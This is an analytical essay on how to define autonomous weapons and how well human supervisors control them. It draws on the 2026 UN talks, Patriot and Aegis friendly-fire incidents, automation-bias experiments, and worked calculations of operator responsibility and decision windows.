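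The sentence about a "specific group of targets" is harder to reconcile with the rest. It seems to exclude a system from the description when personnel have picked the group themselves, which depends on how they use the system. Yet a drone that can search for targets freely keeps that capability even when its crew assign it a particular formation. If capability is the test, the sentence excludes only weapons that can't search freely, but if the test is the crew's choice, the same drone moves in and out of the description from one mission to the next. In den Bosch asked delegates to read the sentences together, but that doesn't settle which test applies.

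The opening words also changed late in the talks. The legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated" with a weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have fallen outside that wording, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new wording means the same thing. Sari doubts this because parts can operate together without being designed to.

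Most of the duties concern use. The ICRC particularly stressed the ban on using a weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. That ban could permit a missile in an empty sea but not in a busy strait. The group used something like the machine view to say which weapons it was discussing and something like the joint view to say what people must do with them. This division is sensible because a fixed description lets states know in advance which equipment the rules concern, while the duties can vary with the setting, as the danger does.

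The ICRC wanted two more rules. One would restrict these weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars, because the status of other objects can change before the weapon strikes. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a military target. The negotiators' draft of December 2025 had included this rule. The other rule would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The July draft included neither, and the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) was still calling for a ban on anti-personnel systems on 3 December.

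Supporters of strict rules were unenthusiastic about the result. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't reflect all the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations.

### Weapons review and responsibility

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A duty of human control requires the people conducting this review to examine training, procedures and displays as well as the machine, and to assess whether the intended users will know enough to judge an attack.

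The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object, not to a category. Someone can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. A thorough review can establish that a crew or its software is able to tell the difference, but somebody or something still has to do so during the attack.

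Sari also warns that the Geneva wording could broaden the reviews. If a sensor or an analysis program counts as part of a weapon system because it could contribute to an attack, a state may have to review equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon. Reviewers might welcome this, because such equipment can introduce fatal mistakes. But they would also have much more to review, and it isn't clear that the delegates intended the broader scope.

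Türkiye isn't a party to the protocol and said that it would review weapons only according to its own duties. According to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said when he introduced a revised draft on 3 September that he had changed the wording on reviews to meet such concerns. In March, by contrast, Stop Killer Robots had wanted negotiators to delete a phrase that distinguished the draft's measures from states' legal obligations, so that the measures could become law.

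The effect on responsibility may matter more. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. Taken alone, this would seem to let a commander give up responsibility by giving up control. A legal duty to keep control avoids this problem, because a captain who leaves the gun on its veto setting with nobody at the console has broken the rule even if the gun never fires. A court wouldn't need to decide whether the gun was autonomous or whose decision it was to shoot.

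### The mandate of 21 November 2026

No such duty binds anyone yet. The experts' report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, where governments had to decide what to do next. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that on 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks and a draft binding protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the CCW committee, proposed 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks.

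The conference agreed on less. According to the legal news service Jurist, the expert group has until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument, and only then will states decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States had favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

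Leaving the form of the instrument open will probably affect its wording. A government risks little by accepting a broad description of autonomous weapons in voluntary guidelines, but it has strong reason to reopen that description if it might determine which of its weapons a binding protocol restricts. Paragraph 25 allows for this, because Türkiye understood it to be without prejudice to later understandings.

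### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon seems at first to have been about the definition of a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In a public statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He didn't reject them in principle, but argued that current AI models weren't reliable enough to run them.

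The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but it insisted on being free to use the models for all lawful purposes. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The two sides were apparently talking about much the same weapons, and they disagreed mainly over whether a supplier may set limits on its customer rather than over the meaning of "fully autonomous".

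The meaning of "fully autonomous weapons" could still have mattered once somebody had to apply Amodei's limit. Directive 3000.09 has no such category. A ship's gun with a human on the loop is an autonomous weapon by the Directive's definition, but it doesn't take humans out of the loop entirely, so Amodei's wording seems to permit it.

OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to the contract language it published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause fits the human-control view, since it doesn't define autonomy. It also shows a risk of that approach, because it requires only as much control as law and Pentagon policy do, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy.

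### Whether a rule on control still needs a definition

A duty to control autonomous weapons still requires a definition of those weapons, because it applies only to them. Critics can fairly conclude that the human-control view postpones the argument about definitions instead of avoiding it.

Governments could avoid having to define autonomy by applying the duty of human control to every weapon. Horowitz and Scharre's three components of meaningful human control make sense for a rifle as well as a drone. Such a rule would also cover software that proposes targets for ordinary bombs, which the Geneva characterisation would leave out, according to SIPRI. But a rule for all weapons would have to be very general, and governments that see no need for new rules on drones are unlikely to accept new rules on all weapons.

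A more modest reply is that the definition can be less precise when its legal consequences are milder. If all autonomous weapons were illegal, a badly worded definition would make a navy give up its guns. The same wording would do much less harm if the navy only had to test the guns, limit where they fire and keep someone at the console, which it probably does already. The rules could then use a broad definition and set out the details in these duties.

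The talks only partly support this reply. On 3 September, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch asked delegates not to discuss the package on the human role or the definition in paragraph 25 in open session, because both were still unsettled. After twelve or more years of talking about control, delegates still found the definition hard to agree on, perhaps because several governments still hoped, or feared, that prohibitions would follow.

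Prohibitions may work better if they define what triggers a weapon instead of defining autonomy. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons designed or used "to be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents one. Its wording closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which defines a mine by what sets it off, so its drafters never had to decide whether a mine is autonomous. The ICRC's ban would cover a drone that attacks anything shaped like a human, but not a ship's gun that fires only at missiles.

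This works for a narrow class of weapons, and even there some cases are hard. A drone that attacks tanks kills the people inside them, but its target profile represents a vehicle. A drone that homes in on mobile phones is harder to classify, since engineers would probably choose a phone as the target only because somebody is carrying it.

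## Whether supervision changes how autonomous a weapon is

Requiring an officer at the console of a ship's gun is worthwhile only if the officer affects what the gun does. Usually this effect isn't visible. An officer with a veto may serve for years without using it, either because the computer makes no mistakes or because the officer doesn't notice them.

Suppose two officers have each watched the gun engage 1,000 targets in exercises and have never stopped it. One checks every track against the airline timetable and would stop the gun if an airliner appeared, while the other would let it fire at anything. Their records are identical, but only the careful officer is supervising in any useful sense. The officers differ in what they would do, which is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped.

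On the joint view, the gun seems to be less autonomous under the careful officer, who is directing it even when leaving it alone. On the machine view, it is equally autonomous under both officers, because it can do the same things. Counting interventions won't tell the officers apart. They differ only when the machine goes wrong, so inquiries into mistaken shots are some of the best evidence about supervision, although they don't cover the mistaken shots that supervisors prevent.

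### The Tornado

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies whatever the radar detects and, according to MIT Technology Review, shows operators the results as icons on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft that it could misidentify.

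During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on 11 occasions. They engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles on nine of them and hit friendly aircraft on the other two, killing three airmen.

One of the aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

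The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria were very broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent fit them. The aircraft hadn't answered because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery couldn't use a simpler, unencrypted challenge because it hadn't loaded the codes. Some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

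The inquiry listed "Autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor. It used "autonomous" to mean that the crew were working with little contact with the rest of the force, not to describe the software. The late arrival of some equipment made the battery more autonomous in this sense, and someone who holds the joint view would use the word the same way.

The summary doesn't specify the firing mode. The crew's decision to launch suggests semi-automatic mode, but Hawley writes that Patriots could "remain" in automatic mode after this incident, which suggests that they were already using it. In either mode, the crew had a minute in which they could have prevented the shot, but their only information came from the machine that had made the mistake. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

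US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and that nobody had been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If those procedures amounted to firing whenever the symbol appeared and no friendly reply came, the crew added little more than a delay to the automatic mode.

### The F/A-18

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a launch. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.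 While searching for the ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker detected an American F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the jet and killed its pilot.

Central Command gave a different account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement made each more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

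The order to make the launchers ready may be what Central Command called an order to launch. But the two accounts still differ on whether anyone meant to fire and whether the radar had detected the aircraft or only interference. Hawley's team read documents from the inquiries and interviewed people who knew the system, so his version deserves some weight. It also explains how a second look could fail so quickly.

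If Hawley is right, the director either didn't know or had forgotten that a ready launcher would fire by itself. An operator who wrongly believes the weapon needs permission to fire isn't in the loop. Supervisors therefore need to know what the machine can do, which is a good argument for describing machines by their capabilities, as those who hold the machine view recommend. Someone who holds the joint view can accept this, but has to judge the division of work by the actual settings and not by what the people involved believe.

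The director could still have ended the engagement, since operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Training people to agree

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory found that tests had repeatedly shown Patriot misclassifying some of the objects it tracked, but this knowledge hadn't reached the people who trained crews (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). It also found that training consisted mostly of rote drills and that the Army often put inexperienced people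 in key positions. The Army's own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training.

The Army believed that Patriot had done very well against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and this made the problem worse because the Army then reduced both the training and the experience of its Patriot crews. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let the skills needed to keep track of aircraft "atrophy".

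The Defense Science Board (2005) concluded in its review of Patriot that the crews' largely automatic way of working would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the crews faced nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a very low error rate could produce a disaster.

The figures also show why it is hard for operators to know how much to trust the system. Patriot mistakenly fired on two of 41,000 friendly flights, so it left about 99.995% of them alone. (The true figure was lower, since many of those flights never came near a battery.) Yet two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Operators who had seen the system handle aircraft correctly for weeks had good reason to trust it in general. But their trust mattered only when the system displayed a missile,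 and they had much less reason to trust it then.

Hawley concludes from these cases that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Taken literally, this means that cutting a training course can make a weapon more autonomous. A defender of the machine view would answer that poor training makes the crew less likely to catch a mistake but doesn't change who selects the target. That seems right for the automatic mode, in which the machine selects targets however well the crew are trained. It is less convincing for the semi-automatic mode, in which the machine needs the crew's approval to fire, because a crew who approve everything produce the same shots as a machine that can fire alone.

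Hawley had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, so he isn't a neutral source, and two shootdowns are a small sample. His better evidence is that crews made similar mistakes in later tests when events departed from the script. He also doesn't think more intervention is always better, because operators who keep intervening during a mass missile attack may be overwhelmed.

The Pentagon's advisers have worried about operators trusting machines too much and about their trusting them too little. In 2005 the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot's operators to have more control over a system they had learned to trust. In 2012 it listed operators' lack of trust among the obstacles to using unmanned systems, and recommended training to build trust. The two recommendations concern different machines, so they don't contradict each other, but a programme to increase trust needs a way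 to tell when operators trust a system enough.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The order did not change the software or take any operators off their consoles. On the machine view, the batteries were as autonomous as before, but on the joint view they had lost nearly all their autonomy in selecting and engaging targets. The joint view is more useful to a pilot flying home over Kuwait, while an official deciding whether to lift the order would want the machine view's description, because the automatic mode was still there.

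### Two cruisers

People can make the same kind of mistake when the machine has selected nothing. In July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), the airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. The crew had identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain heard that it was descending, although the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly showed it climbing.

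The display was accurate but easy to misread. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 now belonged to an American attack aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would presumably have seen a descending aircraft. The captain didn't know about the change, and a senior officer who could have checked the altitude didn't.

A nearby frigate, the Sides, had the same radar data through a data link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter, and its specialists recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. No recorded case comes closer to two crews using the same machine's data, but the comparison is imperfect because the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. It was also the first Aegis cruiser to see combat, and some of its senior officers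 were uncomfortable with the new computers.

The comparison with the Sides gives the joint view some of its best support, because what people did with identical data decided whether the passengers lived. The case also gives some support to the machine view's distinction between how autonomous a weapon is and how dangerous it is, since the Vincennes's missiles were not autonomous and still killed the passengers.

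The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had performed as designed, but the system wasn't designed to tell one type of aircraft from another. That was the crew's job, so it would be wrong to conclude that the computer should have made the decision. The Navy responded by studying for years how people behave under stress and by redesigning parts of the display.

This did not end such accidents. In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The ship hit one jet, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. The Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's finding that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the command centre could not help. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The same article in Air Force Times adds that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for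 almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

People aboard both ships had plenty of formal authority to approve or stop attacks. On the Gettysburg, they had the power to stop the attack, and those in danger even prompted them to use it. A supervisor's power reduces a weapon's autonomy in practice only if somebody recognises when to use it.

### What shootdowns can and can't show

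Bode and Watts argue that air defence has already made human control "meaningless" in some situations. They catalogued 28 systems and studied shootdowns by four of them, including Patriot and the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes. As engineers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling the systems to monitoring them. Monitoring gives operators too little to do for long periods and too much to do when something goes wrong.

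The two researchers say that operators need three things besides the power to abort an attack: an understanding of how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, enough knowledge of the situation, and the ability to question the machine's output. The operators who attacked the Tornado fell short on all three, even though they were at the controls.

At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, and governments generally treat them as unproblematic because people supervise them. Bode and Watts also argue that, as a result, officials have gradually come to accept a very small human role as normal. If so, the long and mostly uncontroversial use of guns like Phalanx is weaker evidence of good supervision than it looks. The supervisors may never have been needed, in which case that record doesn't show whether they would have coped.

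The study looks at failures and is based on documents rather than observation of crews, so it can't show how often an operator recognises an airliner and holds fire. Even the failures are hard to interpret. A Russian-made Buk missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, but how much of the process the crew had left to the machine remains uncertain. An Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020 after warnings that cruise missiles were on the way. Bode and Watts think the crew were probably working manually, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software shouldn't have confused the two.

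If they are right about that, the Iranian case resembles the Vincennes more than Patriot. Frightened people misidentified an aircraft and might have done so with much simpler equipment. The authors reply that calling this "human error" hides how the technology shapes the decision. That is plausible, especially for a crew who had a short-range radar and couldn't reach their superiors. But their reply doesn't separate the effect of automation from the effects of fear, poor communications and lack of practice.

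A better display might help with some of this. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes proposals to show operators part of the reasoning behind an AI system's result. This would have helped the Tornado's attackers if it had revealed how broad the criteria were. But Puscas warns that explanations give operators more to take in, which can reduce their control instead of improving it.

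### Experiments on automated advice

Unlike inquiries, laboratory experiments can compare people who have automated advice with people who don't. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted it.

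The difference of 38 percentage points is large, and it concerns events that the students could easily have noticed. Students with the aid partly stopped checking for themselves, so the person and the machine didn't provide two independent checks. The same risk arises when a person approves targets that software proposes. Still, the experiment measured what happened when the aid failed. The aid was usually right, so the result doesn't show that people do worse with one overall.

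Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to air defence in a survey experiment published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults across nine countries to identify aircraft. Respondents could revise their answers after receiving advice described as coming from either a human or an AI.

People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew more. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. A short introductory course for operators might therefore increase over-reliance before further training reduces it, although a survey comparing people with different backgrounds can't prove that training would have this effect.

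These experiments support the joint view on one point. The same advice influenced some people more than others, so nobody can tell from the machine alone how much a supervisor will contribute. This doesn't refute the machine view, because its defenders never claimed to predict what the supervisor would do. The participants were also students and members of the public, and their mistakes harmed no one. A Patriot crew has more training and much more to lose, including their own lives if they hold fire on a real missile.

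### Measuring the operator's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to quantify the operator's contribution in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They measure how uncertain the outcome remains once one knows everything the automation has done, and attribute that remaining uncertainty to the human.

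They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for an outcome X with probabilities p(x) is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. For a weapon whose software classifies each object as a target or not, let Y be the classification and Z what finally happens, either an attack or no attack. The operator's responsibility is then

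Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z),

where H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y. The score runs from 0, when the automation settles everything, to 1, when the outcome is independent of it.

Suppose the software recommends an attack half the time, and the operator goes against its advice 1% of the time, whether or not it recommends attacking. Attacks and non-attacks are then equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the advice, the remaining uncertainty is −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99, or about 0.08 bits, and the operator scores about 0.08. An operator who goes against the advice 20% of the time scores about 0.72. One who always follows it scores 0, the same as if the software fired without an operator.

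Douer and Meyer use "responsibility" to mean a share in causing outcomes, not blame. They want to expose cases in which an organisation holds operators to account for results that they hardly influenced. Their model gives the same score whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only veto it, because they leave out time and assume that the operator makes a choice in every case. Turning the switch on the ship's gun from veto to approval might therefore leave the score unchanged.

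This goes too far in one respect. An officer who approves every target has a score of 0 but is still necessary for every shot, because a gun that requires approval stops firing if the officer walks away. Once it stops, the formula is undefined, because the outcome is certain and the ratio becomes 0/0. The score measures how much an operator varies the results, but an operator can also affect them in other ways.

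The authors also calculated how the score should change with skill. They assumed that one object in five is a target, that the operator and the machine have separate sources of information, and that the operator combines the two perfectly. They measured skill by how far apart targets and other objects appear, in standard deviations. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling them apart, the operator's share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. A rational operator defers to a much more accurate machine, so improving the machine reduces the operator's share even when the operator makes the final decision.

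The operator's share can rise again if the operator's values differ from those built into the machine. In one of their examples, the machine is three times as good as the operator, and the operator's share is under 10% when both use similar thresholds for attacking. If the operator's threshold is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's, the share rises to between 40% and 50%. An officer who minds killing civilians much more than the software's designers did will overrule it more often, even without better eyesight.

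Defenders of the machine view can use these results to argue that the score doesn't measure autonomy. Fitting a better radar lowers the operator's score, but the gun still can't fire without approval and has gained no independence. Supporters of the joint view can reply that the division of work has changed, because a choice that used to depend on the operator now depends on the radar. Douer and Meyer partly support this reply, since the score applies to a particular combination of human, machine and setting, not to any one part alone.

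### Disagreement and judgment

The formula counts every departure from the advice, regardless of the reason. Suppose half of all objects are targets and the software correctly classifies 80% of targets and 80% of non-targets. The officers in this table differ only in when they overrule the software.

| How the officer decides | Correct decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 80% | 0 |
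| Overrules 1% of it at random | 79.4% | 0.08 |
| Overrules 20% of it at random | 68% | 0.72 |
| Overrules the 20% that is wrong | 100% | 0.72 |
| Tosses a coin and ignores the advice | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 20% | 0 |

The officer who corrects every mistake gets the same score as one who overrules a fifth of the advice for no reason, and the officer who tosses a coin gets the highest score. The measure therefore counts random disagreement as judgment when applied to observed behaviour.

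Douer and Meyer's model assumes a rational operator with separate information, who therefore has a reason for every disagreement, and they acknowledge that this is a best case. Even so, a higher share for the operator doesn't mean better performance. The operator's share is 40% to 60% when human and machine are equally good, but 60% to 80% when they are equally bad, because poor advice gives an operator little reason to defer.

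People can also violate the assumption of rationality by relying too little on a machine, not just too much. In two later laboratory experiments, the same researchers found that their predictions correlated strongly with how much participants contributed, except when participants were bad at the task and had a much better machine. Those participants deferred too little and so took on more responsibility than they should have, though in an officer's records the same behavior would look like admirable independence.

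One could repair the measure by counting only disagreement that carries information about the object. If S is what the object really is, the corrected score would be

[H(Z|Y) − H(Z|Y,S)] / H(Z).

This subtracts the uncertainty about the officer's decision that remains once both the advice and the truth are known. The score for an officer who overrules at random falls from 0.72 to 0, while an officer who catches every mistake still scores 0.72. The score still has to be read alongside accuracy, because an officer who overruled the advice exactly when it was correct would also score 0.72.

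Rare interventions add little to the score in either version. If an officer overrules the software once in 10,000 cases, and attacks and non-attacks are otherwise equally common, the score is about 0.0015. That one case could be an airliner with 290 people on board, but the formula gives it the same weight as any other. A low score therefore doesn't show that removing the officer would be safe. Judging that requires weighing each outcome by how bad it would be.

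Calculating the corrected score also requires knowing what each object really was, which is seldom possible in war. The organisers of an exercise do know, so they could insert false tracks without warning the crew and record how often the crew catches them. Similarly, we could see how careful the two officers at the ship's gun were only if something other than a missile appeared on the screen.

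## What decision speed leaves for the supervisor to do

Even a careful officer needs at least several seconds to check a radar track against the airline timetable, and a fast missile may arrive before the officer has finished. The time available depends largely on things outside the ship, above all the missile's speed and its distance when the radar first detects it.

### The decision window

Suppose a ship defends itself with interceptor missiles, and an enemy missile flies towards it just above the waves. This is called sea-skimming, and it keeps the missile below the radar's horizon for most of its flight. A radar h₁ metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at h₂ metres from about 4.1(√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres away. An antenna 16 metres up can detect a missile flying at 4 metres from about 25 kilometres.

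The crew want to destroy the missile no closer than 5 kilometres from the ship. They have as long as the missile takes to cover the 20 kilometres in between, but the computer needs some of that time to establish a track, and the interceptor needs some to fly out to the meeting point. What remains is the decision window:

W = (D − R)/v − t − R/u

Here D is the distance at detection, R the distance at interception, v the missile's speed, t the tracking time and u the interceptor's average speed. If tracking takes 8 seconds and the interceptor averages 800 metres a second, tracking and the interceptor's flight together take about 14 seconds, however fast the missile is.

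A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 67 seconds to cover the 20 kilometres and leaves a window of about 52 seconds. At 900 metres a second it takes 22 seconds and leaves about 8. Because the 14 seconds are fixed, tripling the speed cuts the window to less than a sixth. At about 1,400 metres a second, there is no window.

The fixed delays also make early detection very valuable. If an aircraft overhead spotted the fast missile at 50 kilometres instead of 25, the window would grow from 8 seconds to 36. Faster software that halved the tracking time would lengthen the officer's window from 8 seconds to 12. Automating one part of an engagement can therefore leave people more time for another, although critics of automation usually assume that each automated step takes something away from people.

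If eight missiles arrive together and one officer divides the window equally among them, each gets about 6.6 seconds at the lower speed and 1 second at the higher. Equal division is a crude assumption, since an officer might treat eight tracks from the same direction as a single raid and make one decision about all of them. That would work well enough for a real raid, but if one of the tracks were an airliner, nobody would have considered it separately.

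### Whether a decision comes in time

As far as time is concerned, we can define how effective supervision is as the probability that a person's decision time, T, is shorter than the window:

E = P(T < W)

Decision time here includes the time to understand the track and press the button. It varies from person to person and from night to night. In the table, its logarithm follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, so an officer with a median of 10 seconds takes between about 6 and 16 seconds roughly two-thirds of the time. The medians in the table are only illustrations.

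| Attack | Window for each missile | E, if the median decision takes 10 s | E, if it takes 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s | 52 s | Over 99.9% | 39% |
| One missile at 900 m/s | 8 s | 33% | Under 0.01% |
| Eight missiles at 300 m/s | 6.6 s | 20% | Under 0.01% |
| Eight missiles at 900 m/s | 1 s | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

An officer who needs 10 seconds to decide can supervise the defence against a single slow missile almost perfectly, but not against a raid, while one who needs a minute is usually too slow even for the single slow missile. A minute may be more realistic for a decision that includes a proper check. The crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute and the captain of the Vincennes had about four, but neither used that time to identify the aircraft.

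Someone who presses the button after one second without looking at the screen scores very well on E. People also hurry when they have less time, mostly by checking less, so E can stay high while their judgement gets worse. E measures only time, which Douer and Meyer's score for the operator's contribution leaves out. It is best read as an upper limit on what a supervisor can contribute, and testers could get a more useful figure by counting only the correct decisions.

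### Approving, vetoing and halting

The same delay has opposite effects under the two settings of the ship's weapons. If the officer has to approve each shot and decides too late, nothing fires, and a missile may hit the ship. If the officer can only veto shots and does so too late, the weapon fires and may shoot down an airliner. A crew under attack will probably find the veto setting more attractive, because the first mistake harms them and the second harms strangers.

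The window runs until the last moment at which a launch would still be useful, but a computer that fires automatically can fire sooner. If it fires as soon as it has a track, the officer has no time to prevent the launch. A veto is therefore useful only if someone has programmed the computer to wait.

Waiting to fire weakens the defence against the slow missile. A ship that fires at once, and again after every miss, can make four attempts before the missile comes within 5 kilometres, if we ignore the time the crew need to see that a shot has missed. A ship that waits the full 52 seconds can make only one. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, the first ship stops the missile about 99% of the time and the second 70% of the time. Against the fast missile, a ship gets only one attempt outside 5 kilometres whether it fires at once or waits the full 8 seconds, but few officers could do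 much in that time.

A radio link to the interceptor can make up for some of this, though an officer can't recall shells fired from a gun. Patriot's operators can abort a missile in flight, and if the ship's officer could do the same, the time for a veto would include most of the interceptor's flight. Against the single fast missile, that time would grow from 8 seconds to about 14, and an officer with a median decision time of 10 seconds would decide soon enough in about 76% of cases instead of 33%.

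Halting further fire after a mistake is a separate task, in which the officer only has to act before the next shot. The cruiser Gettysburg launched the two missiles within about a minute of each other in 2024, so a prompt order to cease fire after the first might have prevented the second. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Marine Corps Times reports that the crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

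The battle watch captain's delay of almost five minutes is a rare measurement of how long a halt can take. It is longer than any window in the table, and it happened because people ignored calls to cease fire or didn't hear them, not because of the software. The Navy partly blamed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025), meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough.

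### How existing weapons divide these tasks

The need for speed has long shaped air defence. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, the former deputy defence secretary Work (2021) traces the automation of American air defences to the kamikaze attacks off Okinawa in 1945 and the later fear of atomic bombers. In the 1980s the Navy introduced Aegis and the Army introduced Patriot, both with automatic modes for raids too large for their operators to handle. Work adds that both can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

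An Aegis crew can approve shots one at a time or let the system fire while they watch. The long range of the ship's missiles often gives them a real choice, at least against slow targets. The captain of the Gettysburg himself decided to fire, and the Navy found that his decision was wrong given all the information available.

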